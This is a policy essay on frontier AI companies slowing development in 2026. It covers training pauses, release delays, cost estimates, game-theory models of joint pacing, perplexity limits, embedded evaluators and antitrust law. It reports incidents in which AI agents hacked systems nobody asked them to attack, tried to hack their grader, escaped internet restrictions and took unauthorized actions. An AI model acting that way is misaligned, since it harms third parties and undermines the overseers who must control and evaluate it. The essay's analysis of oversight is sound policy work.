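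Testing dates would be almost as valuable and much easier to define. For every major model, a developer could publish when testers received it, whether they had the version that was released, what launch date was planned at the time, and whether anyone asked for more time. Researchers could then check whether testing gets shorter in the weeks after a competitor's launch. Testing dates would reveal less than the figures OpenAI has already published on its models' progress in perplexity, a measure of how well they predict text, which it considers commercially sensitive.

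Benton wants companies to report their near misses as well as their progress towards recursive self-improvement. These reports would help with the hardest cases, in which a company cut a test short and was lucky. But companies have the most reason to withhold near misses, since a rival that published nothing would look safer.

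## What does slowing down cost a company, and what does it buy?

Leading developers have slowed down several times when no law or agreement required it. These episodes are the best evidence of what a company loses by slowing down, although most of the details come from the companies themselves.

A company can slow down by delaying the release of a finished model, delaying training, keeping its own staff and agents from using a finished model for a while, or slowing its research into better ways of training models. A company that does one of these usually carries on with the rest, and each kind of delay protects against different dangers. For example, criminals can't buy an unreleased model, but the model can still escape from a test, and its developer can still use it to build a stronger one.

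### Holding back a finished model

OpenAI set an early example of slowing down in 2019, when it called its text generator GPT-2 too dangerous to release in full, according to Tech Trenches. OpenAI worried that people would use it to produce fake news and spam. It released a small version in February, larger ones over the following months, and the full model in November. Anyone could verify the delay by checking which versions were available to download. OpenAI lost little by waiting, because it had no products to sell at the time. But the delay probably had little benefit, since two graduate students published their own version of the full model in August.

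Anthropic gave up more in 2026, when it held back Claude Mythos from February to June. In April it said Mythos was too dangerous for the public. On 9 June, according to The Next Web, it released Claude Fable 5, a version of Mythos that blocks high-risk requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. The delay therefore gave Anthropic time to build safeguards before customers got the model.

Tech Trenches quotes an October post in which Amodei wrote that Anthropic had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Outsiders could see from April onwards that Mythos was not on general sale, but only Anthropic knows what it had ready in February. Fable 5 still topped the major benchmarks as soon as it came out in June, so Anthropic's lead was long enough to cover the wait. If a company in second place had waited, a rival would have sold the same capability first.

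Outsiders may still be able to use a model that a company keeps off the market. An unauthorised group got access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it. A company that withholds a model because the model is dangerous needs security good enough to keep out the people it is worried about.

In September, OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra, a finished model, after its researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Reuters reported that OpenAI had planned to release the model in October. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, so customers waited only weeks for the next upgrade.

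### Pausing training after the Hugging Face incident

During a cybersecurity test in July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including Hugging Face's, and tried to hack the program that graded their work. Nobody was hurt and the damage was small. But Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm that behaved as badly could take over the entire internet, and he urged every frontier company to act as if the incident had happened to it.

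He cited the incident as one of two reasons he decided the industry had to slow down. OpenAI had already cited it in August, when the company announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for models it was preparing for release. In this stage of training, a model practises tasks and gets rewards for good results. According to EdexLive's *OpenAI pauses some frontier AI training as model capabilities accelerate*, OpenAI's other reason was early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. The company used the two weeks to tighten the security of its research systems, attack its own defences in exercises, and monitor its models more closely.

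OpenAI also paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run and restarted it on 28 August, as it later explained in *Path to Astra*. Meanwhile, it continued smaller training runs, partly to test its safeguards. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* quotes OpenAI as saying it had "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling".

OpenAI's second pause was broader. The Press Trust of India reported that on 20 September an agent in a training run got around the company's restrictions on internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. It set no end date and promised to resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards, which OpenAI alone would judge.

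Over the summer, Anthropic had also stopped training some unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents in which its models misbehaved during tests, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*. About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy work, and product teams stopped developing new features. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), each reassigned team had to meet set security criteria before it could return to its old job. Such a rule is better than a fixed number of weeks because a team can't simply wait for the pause to end.

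Slowing down also took engineers' time at OpenAI, where Greg Brockman said the company had suspended a quarter of its production engineering projects during a security drive, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*. Altman had written in September that pacing doesn't mean stopping, but that precautions such as monitoring have significant costs (Exame's *Podemos perder o controle para a IA se corrida superar segurança* (2026)). Neither company has published a dollar estimate.

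Nobody outside these companies could see whether their training machines had stopped during the pauses. We know about the incidents that preceded the pauses partly because other organisations were the victims. The pauses are more believable than most corporate promises because the companies had just had embarrassing accidents and obviously needed to fix their systems. For the same reason, the pauses are weaker evidence that a company would slow down before anything went wrong.

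### Anthropic's steps in November

Anthropic moved pretraining from November to January, and Amodei said no incident or credible suspicion of one had prompted the delay. According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks*, he promised to postpone it further if Anthropic's safety and security work was still not good enough by then. This was therefore the closest thing to a purely precautionary delay, though it came after a summer of accidents across the industry.

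Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic has used the extra weeks to set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. It is also replacing software from outside suppliers with its own, improving its pretraining data and reinforcement learning tasks, and checking whether new training methods would make a model harder to monitor. Dozens of technical staff had moved to safety and security work before the company decided to move more than 100 others.

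The 14-day waiting period delays only the internal use of a new model for research that would make future models more capable. Staff can use the model immediately for alignment, security and other safety work. Anthropic's hold on the general release of some new models also delays sales. Amodei complained of "costly delays" to launches both inside the company and to customers, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

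thezvi puts Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion, or about $1.3 billion a week. If releasing a model late reduced sales by a tenth for six weeks, Anthropic would lose roughly $0.8 billion in revenue. It had $131 billion on hand even before its share listing, so it could easily afford that. Losing large customers to a rival permanently would be much more serious.

More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in a recent quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. A six-week delay in releasing a model would cost less than this figure suggests, because many customers who switched to the newest Claude would have kept paying for the previous one. Anthropic would lose only the sales that went to competitors and the revenue from extra work that customers would have used a better model for.

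### How much time does this buy?

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group whose worked example Gan used, has estimated how far such measures would push back dangerous capabilities. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that the six-week delay to pretraining moves them back by a median of only two to three days. The group also estimated the effect of waiting periods on two milestones:

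| Waiting period | AI that can fully automate AI research | AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days, kept up throughout takeoff | About 2 weeks later | About 4 weeks later |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months later | About 3.5 to 5 months later |

Amodei wants Congress to impose the longer period on every frontier company. Lifland calls the estimates for that period generous, because they assume the rule begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. All of these figures are medians of wide ranges, so they are a rough guide at best.

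A six-week delay in pretraining sets Anthropic back only two or three days because its research continues. Its staff can keep looking for better training methods with the help of existing models. Pretraining that starts in January instead of November will use six more weeks of discoveries, so the next model will arrive later but should also be better. Researchers lose the help that model would have given them during those six weeks.

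Suppose the missing model would have made research 6% faster. In 42 days without it, researchers do work that would have taken 39.6 days with it, so they lose about 2.4 days. More generally, if a new model makes research s times as fast, doing without it for D days costs

D(1 − 1/s) days.

Waiting periods cause a longer delay because they apply to one model after another, and because later models should contribute more to research. If each new model makes research 50% faster than the last, a 14-day wait sets the company back about 4.7 days per model. After three models, the company is two weeks behind where it would have been, and after six it is four weeks behind. These speeds are invented, and the AI Futures Project's model is much more detailed, but delays accumulate in it in the same way.

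Lifland thinks the figure of two to three days is slightly too low. The delay could be longer if the people Anthropic has moved into safety work would otherwise have made important discoveries about capabilities. A company that goes six weeks without a big training run may also learn less about what works at full scale. On the other hand, it can use the spare computing power for research experiments, which would shorten the delay.

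More importantly, counting days doesn't measure safety. If Anthropic secures its weights before a training run begins, they are protected from the start. If it finds a flaw in its pretraining data in December, it can remove the flaw before training a model on the data, whereas in February it might have to start again or hope that later training would cover up the problem. If a company spent six weeks doing such work well, two extra days in its timetable would be worth having.

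The estimate also helps explain how Amodei and his critics can both be right about the size of the delay. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that he called six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is substantial for a company trying to sell the best model this spring, but it hardly changes when AI will be able to automate AI research. Slowing research would give the world much more time than delaying one pretraining run, which is a poor method for a company that wants to provide that time with the least harm to itself.

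### Was it a sacrifice?

Anthropic filed its prospectus on 26 October, and 93 of its 335 pages cover risks, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic already mentioned the postponed pretraining in those pages and gave protecting the weights from theft as the reason. In an essay on safety five weeks later, Amodei described what was evidently the same delay and gave better alignment as a second purpose. Tech Trenches complains that Anthropic presented the delay to investors as a risk and to everyone else as leadership.

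Both descriptions can be true, since a precaution may well cost shareholders money. But the essay describes the same six weeks as the prospectus, so it didn't announce a new sacrifice. The 14-day waiting period does seem to be new. In October, thezvi read the prospectus as ruling out most forms of pacing unless the whole industry took part, but a month later Anthropic was trying one form by itself.

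Tech Trenches also points out that Anthropic kept releasing products. Claude Opus 5.5 came out ten days after Amodei's first essay on pacing, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 came out ten days before Anthropic's shares were listed. Everything the company needed to sell that quarter arrived on time, and customers couldn't see the delayed training run. This fairly describes what Anthropic gave up, but it doesn't show that the delay was fake, because a company that postpones training in November wouldn't expect to lose sales until the resulting model was due, probably well into the next year.

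Critics have suggested less flattering motives for slowing down. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, listed several in August: the leading companies might be trying to stop others from catching up, controlling their spending, or running out of computing power. If Anthropic lacked the chips for a November run, it lost nothing by delaying. These explanations are possible, but there is no public evidence for them, and Siegler thought the companies might instead dislike what they were seeing in their newest models.

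Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of Amodei's essay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, but this is weak evidence that investors expected the delay to cost little. They could already have read about the delay in the prospectus, and index funds had to buy the shares that day because MSCI was adding the company to its global indexes.

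Tech Trenches finds it suspicious that all of Anthropic's warnings in 2026 came close to a product launch or a financing event. But Anthropic released models in September and November, filed its prospectus in October and listed its shares in November, so any warning it published that autumn was likely to come close to one of these events.

Amodei partly accepts the complaint about checking. Tech Trenches quotes him as writing that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", which is why he wants a law. Until there is one, embedded evaluators could do some of the checking. METR had staff inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, and estimated that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Evaluators with similar access could also confirm when pretraining began and which research projects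 used a new model during its first 14 days. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote that an evaluator could judge which work counts as safety research, but he didn't say that anyone would check what happened during those 14 days. Anthropic could answer much of the criticism by having someone check and publish the result.

### What did rivals do meanwhile?

Siegler compares the pauses to a Formula One race under a yellow flag, when all drivers must slow down and nobody may overtake. He adds that AI companies have no formal agreement of this kind. A company that slows down alone does so because it sees signs of danger, and it hopes that the others have seen them too.

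Google had as much reason for caution as anyone. Gemini broke into three companies during a test in May, which Google disclosed in September only after The Wall Street Journal asked about it, according to KTVU. That month Google's Logan Kilpatrick said the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement. Between mid-October and 18 November Google released four Gemini 4 models, according to *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Freedom Bunker's repost of news and hostile commentary. Google said the last of them, Gemini 4 Neon, ranked first on an index of coding agents.

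OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Terra in late October and GPT-6.2 Astra in November, despite its broad pause in September. Customers who wanted something newer than Claude therefore had alternatives in the weeks when Anthropic had planned to start its next training run.

These releases don't show that anyone sped up because Anthropic slowed down. Companies plan and train their models months in advance, so a model that came out on 18 November was almost certainly well under way before Google could have read about the delay. A better test would be whether rivals bring forward launches planned for 2027, or postpone their own training runs. There was a little evidence of restraint spreading in the summer, when Anthropic disclosed its training pause two weeks after OpenAI had announced one. But both companies had just had accidents, so each had its own reason to pause.

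Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* contrasts AI companies with the biologists who met at Asilomar in 1975 and helped keep DNA research from getting ahead of their understanding of its risks. It argues that scientific rivals can sometimes restrain themselves but commercial rivals rarely do. The pauses of 2026 are partial exceptions, because they lasted weeks and the companies kept selling their existing models throughout.

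### What is the time for?

When Amodei opposed slowing down in 2023, he couldn't see what anyone would do with the extra time. He wrote that studying the alignment of such weak models was like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Today's models go wrong in ways researchers can study. He believes an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of disaster, if researchers used it to advance alignment. It would also give the public more time to decide how to use the technology.

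*Pause For Thought*, Astral Codex Ten's summary of a 2023 debate, describes why the contributors were sceptical of short pauses. Many thought a six-month pause in training might delay nothing, because companies needed more than six months to prepare for their next big run anyway. Chips would keep improving during the pause, and when it ended AI might advance in one large jump, leaving less chance to find problems along the way. The companies that cared most about safety would also be the most likely to pause, and would lose ground to those that cared least.

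Anthropic's delay is too short for better chips to matter much. But the argument about preparation applies directly to it, for much the same reason that the AI Futures Project's estimate is so low. Losing ground to careless companies is a bigger worry, and it gets worse the longer a company waits alone.

*AI pause will likely backfire* also objects that alignment research can't flourish while capabilities work is on hold, because the two are almost inseparable. Before GPT-3 came out in 2020, alignment researchers had no general-purpose AI to study and spent much of their time on theory and toy experiments. This argument agrees with Amodei's view in 2023. The objection is less convincing for a pause now, since researchers could spend years studying existing models. It would become convincing again if the dangerous behaviour appeared only in models that nobody had built yet.

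Lifland doubts that even two years would be enough. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years, because companies are nowhere near knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI. His group estimates that Anthropic's steps so far gain a few weeks at most, and that the 60-to-90-day rule would gain a few months. Even if Amodei is right that less time is needed, these measures would provide only a fraction of it.

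### The people who can't wait

Slowing down can also delay cures for disease. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If AI does bring such cures, every month of delay means that more people die before the cures arrive. Amodei's father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and Amodei himself has survived a cancer that would have been untreatable fifty years ago.

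Suppose AI-assisted medicine would eventually prevent ten million deaths a year. If slower development delayed that by one year, ten million people would die who could have been saved. That is an enormous loss, and it would be a mistake to dismiss it because the victims are hard to identify. But even counting only the roughly eight billion people alive today, the delay would save more lives than were lost if it reduced the chance of everyone dying by more than an eighth of a percentage point.

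People will reject the comparison if they think the risk of extinction is negligible or that a year of alignment research wouldn't reduce it. On either assumption, they would be right to regard the delay as almost entirely harmful. The deaths from waiting are also more predictable than the deaths that waiting might prevent, at least if AI is as good at medicine as Amodei expects. Someone with a terminal illness might reasonably prefer a faster pace, since they wouldn't live to benefit from a safer world in ten years.

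A shorter delay does less harm. If Anthropic's postponed training run delays later capabilities by two or three days, it probably delays most AI-discovered cures by no more than that. In the example, a delay of two and a half days would lead to about 70,000 deaths, which is terrible but far fewer than the 1.2 million from a six-week delay. A critic can't argue both that the postponement barely slows AI down and that it holds up medicine by six weeks. New drugs also need clinical trials, and a trial that has to follow patients for three years takes three years whether the model that designed the drug arrived in November or January.

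The effects of slowing down also depend on what a company slows. During Anthropic's 14-day waiting period, its rule prohibits using a new model to make later models more capable, but still allows using it to look for a cancer drug. Holding back a general release does keep the model from outside medical researchers, but a company could give hospitals and universities supervised access while it improves its defences against misuse.

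## How could rivals slow down together?

A company loses less by waiting if its rivals wait too. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh work out when two firms that care only about their own profits would both slow down without a government making them.

### When do profit-seeking rivals hold back?

Each firm in the model chooses a speed at every moment, from zero (pausing) to one (racing), and its capability is the sum of its past speeds. A safety threshold rises at a fixed speed g, between zero and one, whatever the firms do. There is no risk of disaster while the more capable firm stays at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster could happen at any time and would permanently end both firms' profits. A firm's profit grows at rate α when it races and shrinks at a lower rate, β, when its rival races.

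Suppose the firms are level with each other and exactly at the threshold. If both move at speed g, they stay safe. If both race, their profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β) a year, but they risk a disaster. If the disaster rate above the threshold is a constant λ, both do better by pacing when

λ > (1 − g)(α − β).

They may still race. If a firm is slightly ahead of a rival that will race no matter what, it can postpone the danger by moving at speed g for a while. But the rival won't slow down in return, so the firm loses (1 − g)α in growth and prefers to race unless λ is above (1 − g)α.

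For illustration, let α be 20% a year and β 10%, and let safety advance at half of full speed:

| Disaster rate above the threshold | What can last |
|---|---|
| Below 5% a year | Racing, but not joint pacing |
| 5% to 10% | Either, depending on what each firm expects of the other |
| Above 10% | Joint pacing, but not permanent racing |

Faster safety research makes pacing easier. If safety advanced at 90% of full speed, the two cutoffs would fall to 1% and 2%.

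The cutoffs rise with the money at stake, which makes pacing harder to sustain in an industry as lucrative as AI. Suppose a year of joint racing would double both firms' profits, and safety advances at half speed. The firms would then pace only if a year above the threshold carried at least a 29% chance of disaster. Most people would want them to slow down at a much lower risk. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model consider only their own lost profits, and the two economists point out that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also cared about the harm to everyone else.

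In the model, the leader also has to wait while the follower catches up at full speed, before the two pace together. The leader accepts this only if safety isn't too far behind. Otherwise the wait would be so long that it would rather race on and keep its lead, even at the risk of disaster. So if companies put off an agreement for too long, the leader may no longer want one.

Secrecy makes it harder for rivals to slow down together. In another version of the model, firms see a rival's new capability only when the rival deploys it, after a fixed lag. Each firm paces until it sees that the other has raced, and then races forever. But a firm that cheats can race unseen for the whole lag and keep the lead it builds. In the example above, with a disaster rate of 5.5% and firms that discount future profits at 15% a year, pacing lasts only if the lag is no more than about a year. If all those rates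 were ten times as high, the limit would be a little over five weeks. For comparison, Anthropic seems to have had Claude Mythos for about two months before it told the public.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms know exactly where the safety threshold is, eventually see each other's capabilities, and can race to punish a firm that cheats. Real companies need a shared measure of capability, a way to check one another, and a penalty for cheating. Ideally, the penalty would fall only on the company that cheats, because restarting the race as punishment endangers everyone.

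The public calls for pacing supplied little of this. The employees' letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, had 1,386 signatures by September 2026, but its signatories were still asking for help developing the tools. After Amodei's first essay on pacing that month, Musk wrote "Dario is right", Altman agreed, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was correct but the details needed work. Berkowitz wondered whether they agreed on what "slow" meant.

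### What should they measure?

OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) suggested that developers might collectively limit how much frontier capability grows each year, with an international inspectorate like the one for nuclear energy. Hassabis has also favoured such a body. But enforcing the limit would require a unit for measuring capability growth.

Jakub Pachocki proposed one in November 2026, in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. A language model gives a probability to every token that might come next in a text. Perplexity describes how unsure it is on average, so a perplexity of ten means that it might as well be choosing among ten equally likely tokens. OpenAI reports the logarithm:

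log-perplexity = the average of −ln p,

where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A lower score is better. Pachocki matched OpenAI's scores to what its models could do:

| Log-perplexity | What OpenAI saw |
|---|---|
| About 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | Fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 (GPT-4) | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| About 0.76 | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
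| 0.68 to 0.70 | Not known yet, but he expects further "transformative capabilities" |

He wants developers to agree on a limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross it until they can monitor AI behaviour well enough. One condition for crossing it might be a successor to today's monitors, which look for signs of trouble in the reasoning a model writes down. They would then set the next limit.

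A limit on perplexity has advantages over a cap on computing power. Developers keep finding ways to get more from the same chips, and this progress shows up in perplexity but not in the amount of computing power used. A developer can also measure perplexity before anyone has discovered what the model can do. But nobody predicted which capabilities would appear at which score, so the first limit would have to be an informed guess.

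Scores from different companies are hard to compare because companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict the same article equally well overall. One splits it into 1,500 tokens and scores 0.80, while the other splits it into 1,200 longer tokens and scores 1.00. The second looks worse, although the two totals are the same. Dividing the total by the number of characters instead of tokens would fix this. Differences in training data are harder to correct for. OpenAI's published scores measure how well its models predict its own internal code, and a model trained on similar code would do well on that test without being more capable in general.

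Companies can avoid some of this problem by taking the same test. Microsoft ran its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's dataset and scored 0.819, close to the score of the model underlying GPT-5.6 Sol, according to HeadTopics' *OpenAIがAIの進化を測る内部指標「パープレキシティ」を公開、2027年の技術革新ラッシュを見据え開発制限を提唱*. But Microsoft's AI chief warned that companies' own scores are not directly comparable, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. A binding limit would require an independent body to hold a secret test that no company had trained on, including the company that proposed the measure.

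The more serious problem is that perplexity covers only pretraining. Training a model to reason at length before it answers makes it far more capable but doesn't improve its perplexity. Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 scored about the same, though OpenAI made them almost three years apart. A limit set a little below GPT-4's score would probably have allowed GPT-5.2. A company close to a limit could also shift computing power from pretraining to later stages and keep making its models more dangerous without crossing it. So a perplexity limit can serve as an early warning, but it needs a second limit based on tests of what the finished model can do.

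### Who would check?

Six METR employees now have desks at Anthropic, company hardware, and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. Anthropic can't veto what they publish, but it can make them redact information in narrow, predefined categories. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) explains that METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information.

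These terms are better than the ones the companies first wanted. According to a Reuters report carried by CNA, Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, to protect their trade secrets. Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, needs the company's approval to publish.

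Anthropic withholds its model architecture from evaluators because they may also work for other companies, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. Withholding it could hide a major technical advance. But an evaluator who only had to verify a slowdown could do so without the architecture. They would need to know when a training run started, how the model scored on the agreed measure, and what the staff used it for.

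Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision. Large banks know their own risks better than any outsider, so regulators keep examiners permanently inside the biggest ones to spot dangerous behaviour before it hurts the public. Anthropic admits that the comparison is imperfect. AI companies pick their own evaluators, whereas a bank can't choose or dismiss its examiners, who work for an authority that can order it to stop. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, security specialist Jacob Krell added that banks get whole teams of examiners with decades of practice, and that six people "cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He wants the number of evaluators to grow with the capability of the models.

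A team of six has no hope of reading every internal risk review, but it may be enough to confirm that a company has not begun a huge training run, which is a narrower and much easier job.

Pacing requires evaluators at every major rival, because evaluators inside one company can't tell it what its competitors are doing. OpenAI has promised a similar arrangement, and all six companies that signed the White House Accord agreed to independent evaluations, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*. A pilot described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* is a small precedent for using one evaluator across the industry. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models. A shared evaluator could tell each company that the others were still below the limit without revealing how their models worked. Fudenberg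 and Koh name METR as an example of how companies could shorten the time in which a rival can race ahead undetected.

### What happens to a company that breaks ranks?

A penalty deters cheating only if the penalty multiplied by the chance of being caught is bigger than the gain. If a company expects to make $500 million by skipping a required delay, and evaluators would catch it half the time, the penalty has to exceed $1 billion.

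OpenAI has proposed common limits, but Altman and Brockman didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that ignored it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

Amodei's outline for legislation is much more specific. It would cover only frontier developers, who would have to report serious incidents and assess a model's risks before training it, before using it internally and before releasing it. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models for dangers such as cyberattacks and loss of control, and every frontier company would have to admit embedded evaluators. A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve later ones, and a qualified agency could extend the wait. The company could still use the model for safety work immediately.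 The government could stop a company from training or deploying a model above a certain capability if its safety had not kept up. Diario TI points out that Amodei gives no values for these capability thresholds and would leave them to an agency.

The most useful part of the proposal is the power to block a model. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), this power would extend to training and internal use, under clear procedures. A company that cheated by secretly racing ahead could then lose the use of the resulting model, and with it the advantage it had gained. Regulators wouldn't have to estimate how large a fine would outweigh the benefit of being first.

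Applying the waiting period is also easier than judging whether a model is safe. Inspectors would have to find out when training finished and what the company did with the model afterwards. They would still have to decide which work counts as safety research, and a company in a hurry could label much of its capability research as safety research.

### Wouldn't that be a cartel?

Until there is such a law, companies that want to slow down together must agree to do so, and competition law exists largely to stop rivals from agreeing to compete less. American courts normally condemn agreements to fix prices, divide up markets or restrict output without asking whether they did any good. For other agreements, such as joint research and most technical standards, courts weigh the benefits against the harm. If three companies promised one another not to train a stronger model before June, they would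 fairly plainly be restricting output, but it is uncertain which approach a court would take.

Rivals that agreed to slow down might hope to argue that competition was making the technology dangerous. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a similar argument from the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had forbidden its members to compete on price. The society said competitive bidding would lead engineers to cut corners and put the public at risk. The court replied that Congress had decided in favour of competition, and that a trade association could not defend a restriction by claiming that competition itself was harmful.

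European law is even more explicit, since the EU treaty specifically prohibits agreements that limit "technical development". In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete over cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler escaped a fine by reporting the cartel. A pause would be meant to make AI safer, whereas the carmakers' agreement left cars dirtier than they could have been. European law can also exempt agreements whose benefits reach consumers, but the companies would have to show that the restriction was indispensable and didn't eliminate competition.

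Much safety cooperation carries less legal risk. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists several forms, including testing one another's models, sharing reports of incidents and near misses, pooling computing power for safety work, and setting technical standards. Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models in 2025, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, already has an information-sharing agreement. Such exchanges become legally risky when they include prices or launch plans. American companies can also legally lobby together for a law that slows them all down, and any company can slow down by itself.

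Felstead argues that even a weak legal threat can discourage useful cooperation. Anthropic asked regulators in 2024 for guidance on what is allowed, and that same year the federal agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors. Felstead wants new guidance, along with legislation modelled on existing protections for joint research and information sharing. Under a 1984 law, for example, courts must weigh the benefits of registered research ventures, and anyone who wins a lawsuit against one gets ordinary rather than triple damages.

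Legislators should be careful about going further, because companies could use a broad exemption for "safety" to protect their profits. For example, three leading developers might agree to delay their next models and spend the extra months selling the old ones at a high price. An exemption would be safer if a public authority had to approve each pause, publish its terms and end it on a fixed date. A law that sets the limit itself avoids most of the problem, because companies then don't need to reach an agreement with their rivals. Amodei acknowledged in September that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support.

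### What do existing rules do?

Several rules already apply to frontier developers, or soon will. Their effect on the race depends on whether a careless company still gains an advantage over a careful one.

| Rule | What it requires | Does carelessness still pay? |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report serious incidents, protect whistleblowers | Mostly. A company can write a weak framework, and fines stop at $1 million per violation. |
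| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much the same, with a shorter deadline for reporting incidents | Mostly, for the same reasons. |
| EU AI Act's rules for the most capable general-purpose models | Evaluate models, reduce serious risks, secure the weights, report incidents | Less. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover, but the rules centre on models sold in Europe. |
| Tort liability | Pay for harm caused by a lack of reasonable care | Less for ordinary accidents, but still for catastrophes. |
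| White House Accord, September 2026 | Internal controls and outside audits | Yes. Nobody can enforce it. |

SB 53 makes it harder for a company to abandon a safety promise quietly, which protects customers and employees who relied on it. But it also gives companies a reason to promise little, because a vague framework is much harder to break than a strict one.

The European rules do more, because they require every company that sells a powerful model in Europe to deal with the model's risks, whatever the company has promised. For a company with Anthropic's revenue, a 3% fine could be more than $1 billion. Felstead says these duties raise safety practice in a coordinated way. But the rules don't set a common pace for development, and a company might largely escape them if it used a model only in its American offices to build a better one.

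Tort law can raise standards even when legislators don't act. In 1928 two American tugboats lost their coal barges in a storm that radio forecasts had predicted. Neither tug had a working radio, and few tugs at the time did. An appeals court held the owners liable anyway, reasoning that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt an obvious precaution. If one AI company shows that a safeguard is affordable, a court may hold its rivals liable for not using it.

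Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted*, a 2025 proposal, relied on liability law and mandatory disclosure, and would have blocked certain state AI laws for three years while people worked out what else they wanted. This approach is sensible for harms that courts can trace and companies can pay for, but it works badly for a disaster that would bankrupt the company responsible, or one in which nobody can tell whose model criminals used. Amodei wants regulation as well as liability, and Mowshowitz agrees, adding that liability alone gives companies the wrong incentives. Both also want companies to remain liable for negligence even if they have complied with every regulation.

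The Accord is mainly useful as a record of what six companies said they would accept. A signatory that later opposes a law requiring the same audits will have to explain why it changed its position.

### Vaccine makers, nuclear plants and OpenAI's Charter

On 8 September 2020, the heads of nine companies developing COVID-19 vaccines promised not to seek approval for a vaccine until a large trial had shown it was safe and effective. President Trump was pressing for a vaccine before the November election, and Russia had approved one in August without waiting for such a trial. The companies agreed only to complete this final test and otherwise continued to compete hard.

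The pledge worked partly because it relied on the Food and Drug Administration. The agency decided what counted as an adequate trial, examined the data, and could refuse to authorise a vaccine. Pfizer and BioNTech applied in November and received authorisation in December, so the promise probably delayed them very little. But it made it harder for politicians to push the companies, or the regulator, into acting early. AI companies could already make a similar pledge about testing, but no agency yet decides whether a model has passed.

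American nuclear utilities went further. In 1979, months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Every company that runs a nuclear plant belongs to it. INPO's teams, which include staff on loan from other utilities, visit each plant about every two years and grade it. Company heads learn how their plants compare with everyone else's, and a bad grade can raise a plant's insurance premiums. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut down the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania because operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then criticised the owner's management so severely that the company's two top executives left the next year.

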